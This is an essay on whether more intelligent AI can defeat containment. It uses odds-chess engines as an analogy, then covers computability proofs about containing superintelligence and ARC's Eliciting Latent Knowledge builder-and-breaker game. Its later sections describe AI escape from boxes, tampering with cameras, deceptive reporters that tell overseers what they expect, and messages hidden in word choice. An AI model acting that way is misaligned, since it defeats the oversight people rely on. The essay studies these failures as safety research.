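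Readers noticed that he had chosen an unsuitable opponent. Stockfish looks for the move that holds up best against perfect replies, so when it is a queen down it doesn't favor traps that only a human would fall into. It also hadn't been trained on games that begin that way. Some of the readers thought that an engine built to exploit weaker players would do far better, though they couldn't have said what moves it would make.

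### What a knight, a rook or a queen is worth

The developers of Leela Chess Zero have since built such engines. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume a weaker opponent. With ordinary networks, the program's play got worse quickly as they removed more pieces. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that it sometimes played as if its missing bishops were still on the board. The developers then trained a network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players.

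The resulting engine plays differently from a normal one. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in these games finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means losing another pawn or two. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the programs, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that they avoid even exchanges because having eight pieces against nine is better than having four against five. More computation helped only up to a point. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier versions became weaker at odds chess if they examined more than about 800 positions per move when starting without a queen, or 20,000 when starting without a knight, because they began to play like engines built for even games. A new search method then gained them about 150 points.

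The table gives some of the results. The times are the minutes each human had for the whole game plus the seconds added after every move. Leela usually moved within a second or two, so a longer game mainly gave the human more time to think.

| Leela plays without | Human opponent | Time | Score (Leela first) | Leela's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, ordinary network | David Navara, 2024 | Mostly 3+2 | 3–7 | 30% |
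| Knight | Awonder Liang, 2024 | Mostly 3+2 | 9½–4½ | 68% |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 15–3 | 83% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, 2025 | 60+30 | 3½–4½ | 44% |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | 3+2 | 8½–½ | 94% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3+2 | 9½–4½ | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 44½–14½ | 75% |
| Rook | Club players to international masters, 2025 | 90+30 | 22–9 | 71% |
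| Queen | Players rated over 3,000 at Lichess bullet | 1+0 | 363–83 | 81% |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, according to *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and they played the engine nine months apart under the same rules and with the same handicap. Between the matches, the developers built an attacker for that particular handicap, and the engine's share of the points more than doubled.

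Caruana was the world number two when he lost, as Kaufman reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2,473, won his match. The difference in results was largely due to time. The Vietnamese newspaper VnExpress, in *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, reports that Benjamin won his first two games by steering into closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a known weakness of engines.

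*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates how much extra time helps Leela's human opponents. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at about 2,909 in blitz against the top grandmasters, and at 2,321 in slower games against a much weaker field. The project attributes the difference of roughly 600 points to the extra time. It estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight.

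If Leela's strength in even games is about 3,600, as VnExpress reports, a knight is worth roughly 1,000 rating points to a player at that level, though this estimate mixes ratings from different player pools. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent scores about one point in every 317 games. An extra knight makes the match even, provided the weaker player has time to think.

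The same knight is worth much less to a weaker player. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, put its value at around 1,000 rating points for international masters but only about 600 for players rated 1,800, because beginners soon lose a piece anyway. According to a forum post about *LeelaPieceOdds*, players rated below 1,500 may need an extra queen and two extra rooks to beat it. By that standard, titotal would have no chance against it with only an extra queen, though he did well against Stockfish with that advantage.

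These scores probably overstate the engine's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start to win move on to harder games while those who lose keep trying, and that Leela's speed tempts people to hurry. The Jerusalem players had prize money and up to 90 minutes to think. Even there, nobody won with an extra rook unless Lichess's software scored their moves at 97 per cent accuracy or better, and some people lost with scores over 90 per cent. Leela won from lost positions by keeping the game complicated until its opponent made mistakes, not by some hidden method.

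In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won 20–14.

The forecast about AlphaZero was badly wrong for fast chess, at least once somebody built the right engine. It may well be right for slow chess, since a grandmaster who can compete with an engine when he has an extra knight should do much better with an extra queen. titotal's general conclusion also still holds, but he treated his games as a measure of what intelligence could do without a queen, when they measured only what Stockfish could do. The games were unlikely to reveal ways to beat a human from that position, even if such ways existed.

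### Which game a safeguard resembles

The amateur is confident that Stockfish will beat her because there is a long record of games between people and engines, played under known rules from a known starting position. The critic of the isolated computer has at best a poor substitute for any of these. Nobody has watched a superintelligence attack a safeguard. If the critic says only that the superintelligence would win because it is smarter, she is assuming that the contest is even enough for intelligence to decide it.

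The engineer is trying to design the starting position. Removing the network card is like taking one of the AI's pieces off the board, and he hopes to leave it with little more than a king. But he may have missed some of its pieces, as he did when he overlooked the radio waves from the computer's memory. Unlike the engineer, a chess player can see all of her opponent's pieces, and none of her own will change sides during the game, as a gatekeeper may.

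titotal accepts much of this. He lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent side outside chess. Against them he sets the possibility that people catch a rogue AI early, while it still depends on them for electricity and has the world's militaries against it. He also thinks that people working with a weaker AI which they can control might defeat a stronger one which they can't.

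How the games are scored also matters. Benjamin won his match but lost the fifth game. If each game had been an escape attempt, with a draw enough to contain the AI, that loss would have let it escape. A safeguard that holds 99 times in 100 has only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attempts.

Some measures do look like large handicaps. If an AI may only answer yes or no to questions whose answers people can check, it has few moves, and its operators can examine most of them. The game is much closer to even when an AI talks freely for months with people who act on its advice. The isolated computer with one text channel falls in between, and exactly where depends on facts about hardware and people that neither side knows completely.

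A critic who expects escape to get easier as AI systems improve can test that on weakened safeguards. But the jump between Navara's match and Liang's is a reason to interpret the trend cautiously, since a general-purpose attacker may do far worse than one built for the task.

The same history gives the engineer some comfort. Leela's developers had an imitation of human players to train against, and they chose openings partly by how well these worked on people. Their programs had played more than a million games by December 2025. An AI with one chance to deceive its guards would lack that practice, though it might learn enough about people in some other way.

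### What chaos limits

Hoel has a second reason to doubt that intelligence can overcome a large disadvantage. He asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. Heninger and Johnson develop this argument in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023). They observe that a superintelligence could do little better than humans at a task if it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. They place many predictions about chaotic systems in the hard group.

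In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ₀ and grows as δ₀e^(λt), it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ at time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors grow tenfold every three days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only nine days. Present weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson argue that more intelligence can't remove this limit, since quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

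Several readers replied that an agent can often get what it wants without predicting what will happen. People deal with the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can still reach it. One reader argued that chaos helps an agent steer a system, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* suggested that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead.

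Steering also has limits. Another reader answered that an agent has to keep observing and correcting a chaotic system, and that the system drifts away once contact ends. Opponents who are watching can also push back or make some of their choices at random so that nobody can plan around them.

How much chaos affects a boxed AI depends a good deal on how the AI can communicate. An AI that can send only one message, and never learns the result, has to predict how people will react, but one that talks to a gatekeeper for hours can adjust after every reply. Tuxedage had prepared far more lines of attack for SoundLogic than he could use, so he didn't need to know in advance which would work.

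## A proof that containment cannot be guaranteed

A critic of containment who had a proof would not need evidence like chess's long record of games. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) seem to offer such a proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue from a theorem about computer programs that total containment is impossible in principle, without having to say how a superintelligence would get out.

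### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be hard to tell which a given program will do. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, says there is no such number, so if it is true, the program runs forever. No exception is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, but however long the program has been running, it might stop at the next number.

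The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

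### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that we have a procedure Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and returns TRUE exactly when running R on D would harm humans. They then define a program called HaltHarm, whose input is another program T together with an input I for T. HaltHarm has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something that harms humans.

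HaltHarm reaches step 2 only if T stops. T can't hurt anyone in the meantime, because it is just a calculation. So

HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans ⇔ T halts on I

Anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem. They could find out whether T halts on I by computing Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)), without running HaltHarm. Since Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, Harm can't exist.

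The paper applies this to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program, that its input is the state of the world and could contain any program, and that it has at least one operation that harms humans. Predicting what the machine would do on every input then includes predicting what HaltHarm would do.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem says that no single procedure is right about everything. If P is a procedure that always finishes,

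¬∃P ∀(R, D): P is right about (R, D)

It is easy to mistake this for a much stronger claim, that some particular system defeats every possible check:

∃(R, D) ∀P: P is wrong about (R, D)

The stronger claim is false. A given program on a given input either does harm or doesn't, so either the procedure that always answers "harmful" or the one that always answers "harmless" is right about it. We may not know which, but the theorem doesn't imply that we can never find out.

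The theorem also gives very little support to a critic who cites it to show that an AI would escape from the engineer's isolated computer. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly, and ask whether experts could test it inside the box and verify that it was safe to release. They call a machine containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A box that nobody ever opens doesn't meet this definition, because it stops harmless actions too. The proof even assumes that T can't affect the outside world while it runs.

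The paper concludes that in the best case we must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But these errors need not be dangerous. A checker that rejects every program never approves a harmful one, and its only mistakes are rejecting harmless programs. So under the theorem an engineer can still be as safe as he likes, if he is willing to give up some useful programs.

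### The response from Cambridge

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, replied within weeks because many popular summaries had presented the paper as proof that nobody could design complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

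This deals with most misuses of the theorem, but perhaps not all of them. HaltHarm is a single program, and only its input varies, but an engineer still could not check it for every possible input. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on something similar when they assume that a superintelligence could receive any input and run any program.

CSER acknowledges that assumption and rejects it. Developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, so we don't call them unpredictable in principle.

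Alfonseca and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, though they anticipate the point in their paper. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, and give train scheduling as an example. But they think we will want superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that these need a general programming language and the whole state of the world as input. This judgement about what useful AI requires may be true, but the theorem doesn't support it.

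CSER is right about what the theorem proves. But its Pythagoras analogy shows only that a proof of safety might exist for a particular AI, not that anyone is close to finding one. The response concedes that AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### What the ways out cost

The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes runs forever. Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that such a checker would be unusable, because nobody could tell whether it was still analysing the threat. But its operators could set a deadline and reject every program it hadn't proved safe by then. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, also rejects whatever it can't prove safe.

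Running only the programs that an error-free checker certifies as safe always excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, constructs such a program for any checker that never certifies a harmful one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. The checker can't certify it without making a mistake, so the program searches forever and harms nobody. That program does nothing useful, but the checker may reject useful ones too. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. His error-free methods could certify whether a program ever performed a forbidden operation for 98.2 per cent of them. They could certify whether a program kept a secret for 42.6 per cent of those whose true status he could establish.

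AI systems are much harder to certify than four-line programs, and nobody has a definition of "harms humans" precise enough to use in a proof. We may be unable to certify even a short program against a precise rule. If we change the Goldbach program so that it opens a safe when it finds an exception, proving that it never opens the safe requires proving Goldbach's conjecture.

The engineer could instead allow only the kinds of program he knows how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, suggest building AI from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could check them all. In practice this is infeasible even at 300 bits, or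 fewer than forty characters of text, because there are more possible inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as the network produces it and replace any bad one with a harmless dummy. This slows the system and may make it less accurate. Somebody also still has to write the function that recognises bad outputs, and they consider this the main difficulty. The guarantee covers only one output at a time. If developers put the network in a loop where it acts, sees the result and acts again, as AI agents do, the loop may never finish unless something forces it to stop.

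Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that restricting an agent to a list of approved tools fails if one of the tools is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The agent can use only approved tools and still give the interpreter a dangerous program as data. To prevent this, the engineer would have to stop the agent from running code that it writes, but running such code is a large part of what people now use agents for.

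If a program's running time is limited, every question about it can be answered, because an engineer can watch it run in a sandbox until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program. A program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early verdict on that program is wrong. When the program is an AI that acts in the world, a sandbox test also has to reproduce how the world would respond.

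Franco and Gershenson get a similar result for agents with limited memory. Suppose an agent remembers its last L results, each a whole number from 0 to B, and a tester can observe what it would do in any situation but can't read its code. For some agents, the tester needs at least

(B + 1)^L + L − 1

observations to be sure that the agent is safe. With ten results and numbers up to 999, that is about 10³⁰. Reading the code doesn't remove the difficulty. The problem is then "PSPACE-complete", which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no fast solution.

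It is often easier to limit what a program can do than to predict what it will do. An isolated computer can run any program, and the engineer doesn't need to know whether one would try to send a file over the network, because there is no network card. The theorem doesn't apply because its proof assumes that a harmful operation is available. But the engineer has to think of every harmful operation, and he missed the radio waves. He also gives up whatever good the AI could have done with the operations he removes. If he lets the AI answer only yes or no, it can't write the recipe for a new drug. If he lets it write freely to a gatekeeper, he has to worry about what the gatekeeper will do. Franco and Gershenson compare a person who acts on a chatbot's advice to an interpreter that runs whatever program it receives.

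### Newer proofs

Several recent papers extend the argument to current AI systems. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) both use Rice's theorem, a 1953 generalisation of Turing's result. The theorem says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. CSER's objection applies to any argument that rests on this theorem, because the theorem is about all programs, not the particular one an engineer is checking. *The Two Boundaries* in effect accepts this, since it presents a choice between restricting what programs can express and giving up on a general method.

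Franco and Gershenson come closer to avoiding the objection. They describe a single agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. For some choices of the first program, no procedure can determine which inputs lead the agent to do harm. Real agents also write and run code, so developers have mostly not followed CSER's advice to avoid arbitrary programs. But Franco and Gershenson designed their agent to be impossible to predict, and their proof doesn't show how often real agents resemble it.

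One of their results does give an attack story against a specific measure. No finite blacklist can block every version of a dangerous program, because even a student could add useless instructions to a listed program and get an unlisted one that does the same thing.

Pérez-Acle says he isn't claiming that deployed agents fail. He also measured the error rate of a time-limited test on 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent of which were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. Watching for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length.

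The results were different when he wrote a program to defeat each checker. He tried eight checkers at eight time limits. The one that ran the program for the whole limit was right every time. The one that ran it for half the limit was wrong every time, and so was the one that flipped a coin. A superintelligence trying to get past a checker might behave more like these programs than like the random ones, so the random results shouldn't reassure the engineer much. But he would still be foolish to replace his half-length test with a coin flip.

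A critic who relies on the theorem doesn't have to imagine an attack, and the engineer can't answer her by patching one. But she can't use it to show which of two imperfect checkers is better, or whether either is good enough. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that we also can't prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but admit that computability theory can't settle the question.

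## ARC's builder and breaker game: how detailed a failure story must be

A critic who cites the computability theorem can reject every general safety check without describing an attack. Paul Christiano, by contrast, rejects a safety measure only once he can tell a plausible story of how it would fail. He runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to align future AI systems with human interests.

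He studies training methods as safety measures, and he most wants to avoid producing an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. In 2021 he described his research as alternating between thinking of a training method that might prevent this failure and looking for a story in which the method produces it anyway. If he finds a story, he looks for a method that would not fail that way. If he can't find a story, he specifies the method more fully, because a precise proposal is easier to attack. He also discards methods that would leave an AI unable to compete with unsafe ones.

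He hoped to find a precise method for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story, and he put the chance of finding such a method at 25 to 50 per cent. Even then he wouldn't have a proof of safety. At best, he expected to have some convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a story. Those attempts would be a far more serious search than a gatekeeper's few minutes of introspection, though humans would still be doing the searching.

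### Adding detail until a story breaks

Christiano checks a story by adding details and seeing whether they contradict one another or anything he knows about the world. He withdrew one story about a method called imitative generalisation. The method searches for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict what a camera will show. People with such a description should also be able to tell when an AI's plan involves hacking the camera.

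In the story, the AI has learned to simulate the world atom by atom. The search therefore produces a description of atoms and a rule for computing the video from them. The description leaves out which atoms make up a person or a camera, because those facts would make it more complicated without improving its predictions. People can then predict the video without knowing that somebody has hacked the camera.

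This was impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate every atom of itself. Christiano dropped that version, but the problem came back when he supposed the AI reasons partly by rules of thumb and partly in terms that are merely unfamiliar to people. He thinks this could probably happen.

So asking for detail refuted one story, but its replacement survived partly because it is vaguer. A computer is obviously too small to simulate all its own atoms, but nobody can calculate what an AI with unfamiliar concepts would need.

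### Two rounds with the SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) present the procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail. Their running example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond.

An AI operates the vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate samples of these videos, and the AI picks actions that lead to videos they would like. The actions are too complicated for people to follow, so the AI may pick a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor must have accounted for the tampering to predict the video correctly. The builder therefore wants to add a reporter, a component that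 reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Each round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the AI and the people might think that could make the training fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter he hopes the training would produce in that case.
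4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, and may ask for more details in order to find a contradiction.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another method.

To win, the breaker has to show that the AI understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, "the diamond is in the room" is plainly false. If he replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years, people could argue about whether the diamond is still there, so the breaker should choose the quick swap. And if the AI's predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because the fake is there, the AI presumably knows that the real one is gone.

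The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy scenes, where people can tell what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about hard ones. As a test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities) but use different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has one for where the diamond is.

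The builder hopes training will produce a *direct translator*, a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the person's and so reports what the predictor has worked out. The breaker answers that training could instead produce a *human simulator*, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers on easy scenes, so both fit the training data equally well. When the camera has been hacked too cleverly for people to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

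The builder might object that real AI systems don't reason so tidily. Christiano and colleagues reply that the test case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and that their method must not fail in it, however unlikely it is.

For the next round, the builder asks a trusted person to operate the vault and try to fool the observers. The operator then labels the scene, since she knows what she did. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software if they looked. The operator exploits flaw 9. The observers think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, check those, and conclude that nobody has tampered with anything. A reporter that copies the observers now gets this scene wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

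The breaker answers with a better human simulator, which still uses only human concepts but checks for all hundred flaws and so catches number 9. It fails only on tricks that the predictor also misses. The direct translator fails on those too, so the new data doesn't favour either reporter. The two reporters differ later, when an AI finds an attack that uses knowledge outside the human concepts. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent, "based on physical principles a human doesn't understand".

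### The missing physics

Nobody says what the fact about transistors is, so an engineer who asked how the AI would get past his camera might feel that his question hasn't been answered.

But the measure under attack is the training method, and the breaker's story against it is quite complete. The breaker specifies the bad reporter, explains why it scores as well as the good one on every training example, and identifies the kind of scene in which the two give different answers. The builder can dispute any of this without knowing how transistors work. The story doesn't explain how the AI would tamper with the camera. The breaker simply assumes that a capable enough AI could do so unnoticed, which is the circumvention objection itself.

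So the story gives someone who doubts that objection no new reason to believe it. A doubter might answer that enough cameras watching one another would catch any tampering. Christiano and colleagues agree that setting up many independent sensors is a good idea, but they don't want to depend on that working against very sophisticated systems. They want a training method that would be safe even if the assumption were true.

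In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Cotra says the robber may use technology beyond human comprehension, as long as people can understand the outcome, that the diamond is gone. Similarly, Arbital's medieval householder could feel the cold air without understanding the air conditioner.

The blank fits awkwardly with one of the game's principles. Christiano and colleagues leave many details vague, as a mathematician may leave a proof informal, on the understanding that they could always be more precise if asked. But nobody can be more precise about physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues can avoid this problem by using a toy world whose rules they know but its imagined inhabitants don't. The report uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by a few simple rules, in which one can reason about single cells or about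 larger moving patterns called gliders.

A builder could also test the structural part of the story with ordinary physics. He could choose overseers who have never heard of some known hardware flaw, train a reporter on their answers, and check whether it reports the flaw when an AI exploits it. If the reporter did, the breaker could still say that another AI might turn out differently, but the builder would have learned something about real systems.

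The breaker has a weaker story when the builder gives people AI assistants to do science for them, so that they might learn about the transistors in time. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors, may find some things using fewer resources than any science people can follow. For example, a network might predict how a protein folds with far less compute than one that could also explain why. With the resources available, people would then be unable to learn some of what the AI knows.

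A footnote in the report considers a breaker who just says "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a certain fact in a certain way. Christiano and colleagues don't see how the builder could catch such a breaker in a contradiction. That breaker has stopped telling a story and gone back to objecting without one. The builder's remaining hope is a general argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. The report allows for such an argument, but nobody had one.

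### How much detail is enough

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar difficulty when he summarised Christiano's method for the Alignment Newsletter. His basic worry is that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought a training method produces, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. It seemed to him that a breaker could raise this worry against any proposal.

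Christiano replied that the worry didn't have quite the right "type signature", a programmer's term for a function's kinds of input and output. Shah had given a reason to be afraid, but Christiano wanted a description of events that ends with something bad happening. He accepted that one could begin with the trivial story that the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened. The breaker then has to find out whether that story is plausible, which it is if there is some plausible way to fill in all its details.

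Shah then offered a template in which the designers fail to consider some circumstance C. Their AI learns a rule of thumb H, which works in every circumstance they considered but fails in C, and then C happens. He couldn't say what C and H were, because the designers he had in mind would have AI assistants and could think of anything he could. But the template was consistent with everything he knew about the world, and that seemed to be Christiano's standard.

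This is the imagination rejoinder in the form of a story with blanks in it, and Christiano didn't reject it. He said he starts roughly there, but would then ask what about H and C leads the AI to kill people. A complete story would specify every one of the AI's billion or more parameters, so he asks for more detail, in whatever direction he likes, only a limited number of times before conceding that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah said he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions, but that this was a remark about himself and not about the method's merits.

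So the method has no rule for when a story is detailed enough. In practice, a breaker has to supply the details that affect whether the measure fails. In the SmartVault stories, the breaker needn't say who is president but must describe how the reporter gets its answers. Shah's template leaves out exactly what a builder would need to know to fix the measure. The transistor story leaves out only the physics, and a builder who knew the physics could block that one attack without changing what the reporter does.

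### The arithmetic of detail

Every detail that makes a story easier to examine also makes it less likely to be true. Suppose that a story has five steps, each with a probability of 0.7 given that the earlier ones happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so it is probably false, although each step is likely. The probabilities must be conditional in this way. An AI that can find an unknown flaw in a camera can probably exploit it too, so anyone who treats those as separate strokes of luck will get too low a figure.

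Suppose next that a critic has ten such stories and that they are independent. The probability that at least one is true is

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

An engineer could go through all ten, correctly judge each of them improbable, and still be wrong to conclude that his measure is safe.

But the stories people tell about AI are rarely independent. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that all its counterexamples rest on an "ontology mismatch", a difference between the AI's variables and people's. If powerful AI systems think in human terms, all those stories fail together. The next table keeps the ten five-step stories but lets them share some steps, while the remaining steps are independent.

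| Steps that all ten stories share | Probability that at least one story is true |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| One | 0.66 |
| Three | 0.34 |
| All five | 0.17 |

If every attack story depends on the same step, and that step has a probability of 0.7, the probability that at least one attack succeeds is at most 0.7, however many stories there are. A critic with a long list of attacks should therefore say which steps they share, and an engineer can answer her most efficiently by starting with those steps.

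People are also bad at judging detailed stories. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) argue that people often break the conjunction rule, which is that A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because a combination of events can seem more typical than one of its parts. In one experiment, one group of forecasters estimated the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group estimated the chance of such a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group saw only one of the statements, so the first group can't have taken the break in relations to mean a break without an invasion.

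Tversky and Kahneman add that instances of a narrow category can be easier to imagine than instances of a wider one. This may be why an engineer shrugs at "it would find some way" but starts to worry when he hears about the transistor attack. If the transistor attack would work, then some attack would work, so the general claim is at least as probable as the specific one. His reaction may still be reasonable if the story taught him about a weakness he hadn't considered, but then he should also become more worried about attacks in general.

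A breaker needs only one plausible case to win ARC's game, however improbable that case is. So a breaker who has defeated twenty training methods has not shown that any of them would probably fail in a real system. ARC says that its counterexamples may or may not come up in practice.

### Paying people to build

At the start of 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder. It offered $5,000 for a proposal that survived all the published counterexamples, so that the breaker would have to assume something new about the world to defeat it. The proposal didn't have to solve the problem. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. It warned that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise".

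Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes for eight of them. The contest received 197 proposals in total, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize.

ARC published a counterexample for each main family of proposals, and these families covered about 90 per cent of the submissions. One family required the reporter to be continuous. Imagine a series of robberies in which the thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time. Once the picture goes up between two frames, people stop noticing. The direct translator's answers hardly change at that point, but the human simulator's flip from "stolen" to "safe", so a builder might penalise sudden flips. ARC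 answered that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so the direct translator might flip even more often than the human simulator.

The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. Honest answers ought to carry more useful information than a guess about human beliefs. ARC's simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides messages in its choice of words. ARC judged that a reporter can essentially always do this, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals that this counterexample defeated.

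Some entrants had blocked the trick by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency. To defeat those proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its messages in claims people can't check, such as claims about events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and paid the entrants a prize.

These decisions suggest that it's better to grade an attack story by how much it assumes beyond what everyone has already granted, as ARC did, than by how many details it has. By that standard, a builder makes progress when the least demanding remaining attack requires a more unusual world, even if an attack always remains. For one proposal, which compressed the predictor's knowledge before the reporter saw it, ARC admitted that it wasn't clear whether any real computer could carry out its counterexample.

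ARC was both breaker and referee. It says it made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It also found that most entrants had explored ideas it had already considered, which may mean that ARC had searched thoroughly or that people who have read the same long report tend to think of the same things.

### From failure stories to failure rates

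In December 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25 per cent chance that major progress would change the outlook within a year. No solution has appeared, and a later reviewer, commenting under the report's announcement, wrote that the problem was still open as far as they knew.

ARC turned to mathematics that it hoped would help. It described one question as central to its approach, which was how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In a 2025 ARC update, one researcher reported the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress since first interning there in 2022. *Heuristic explanations*, an outside review of ARC's agenda, still lists the agenda's target as the worst case and estimates that one to ten people work on it full time.

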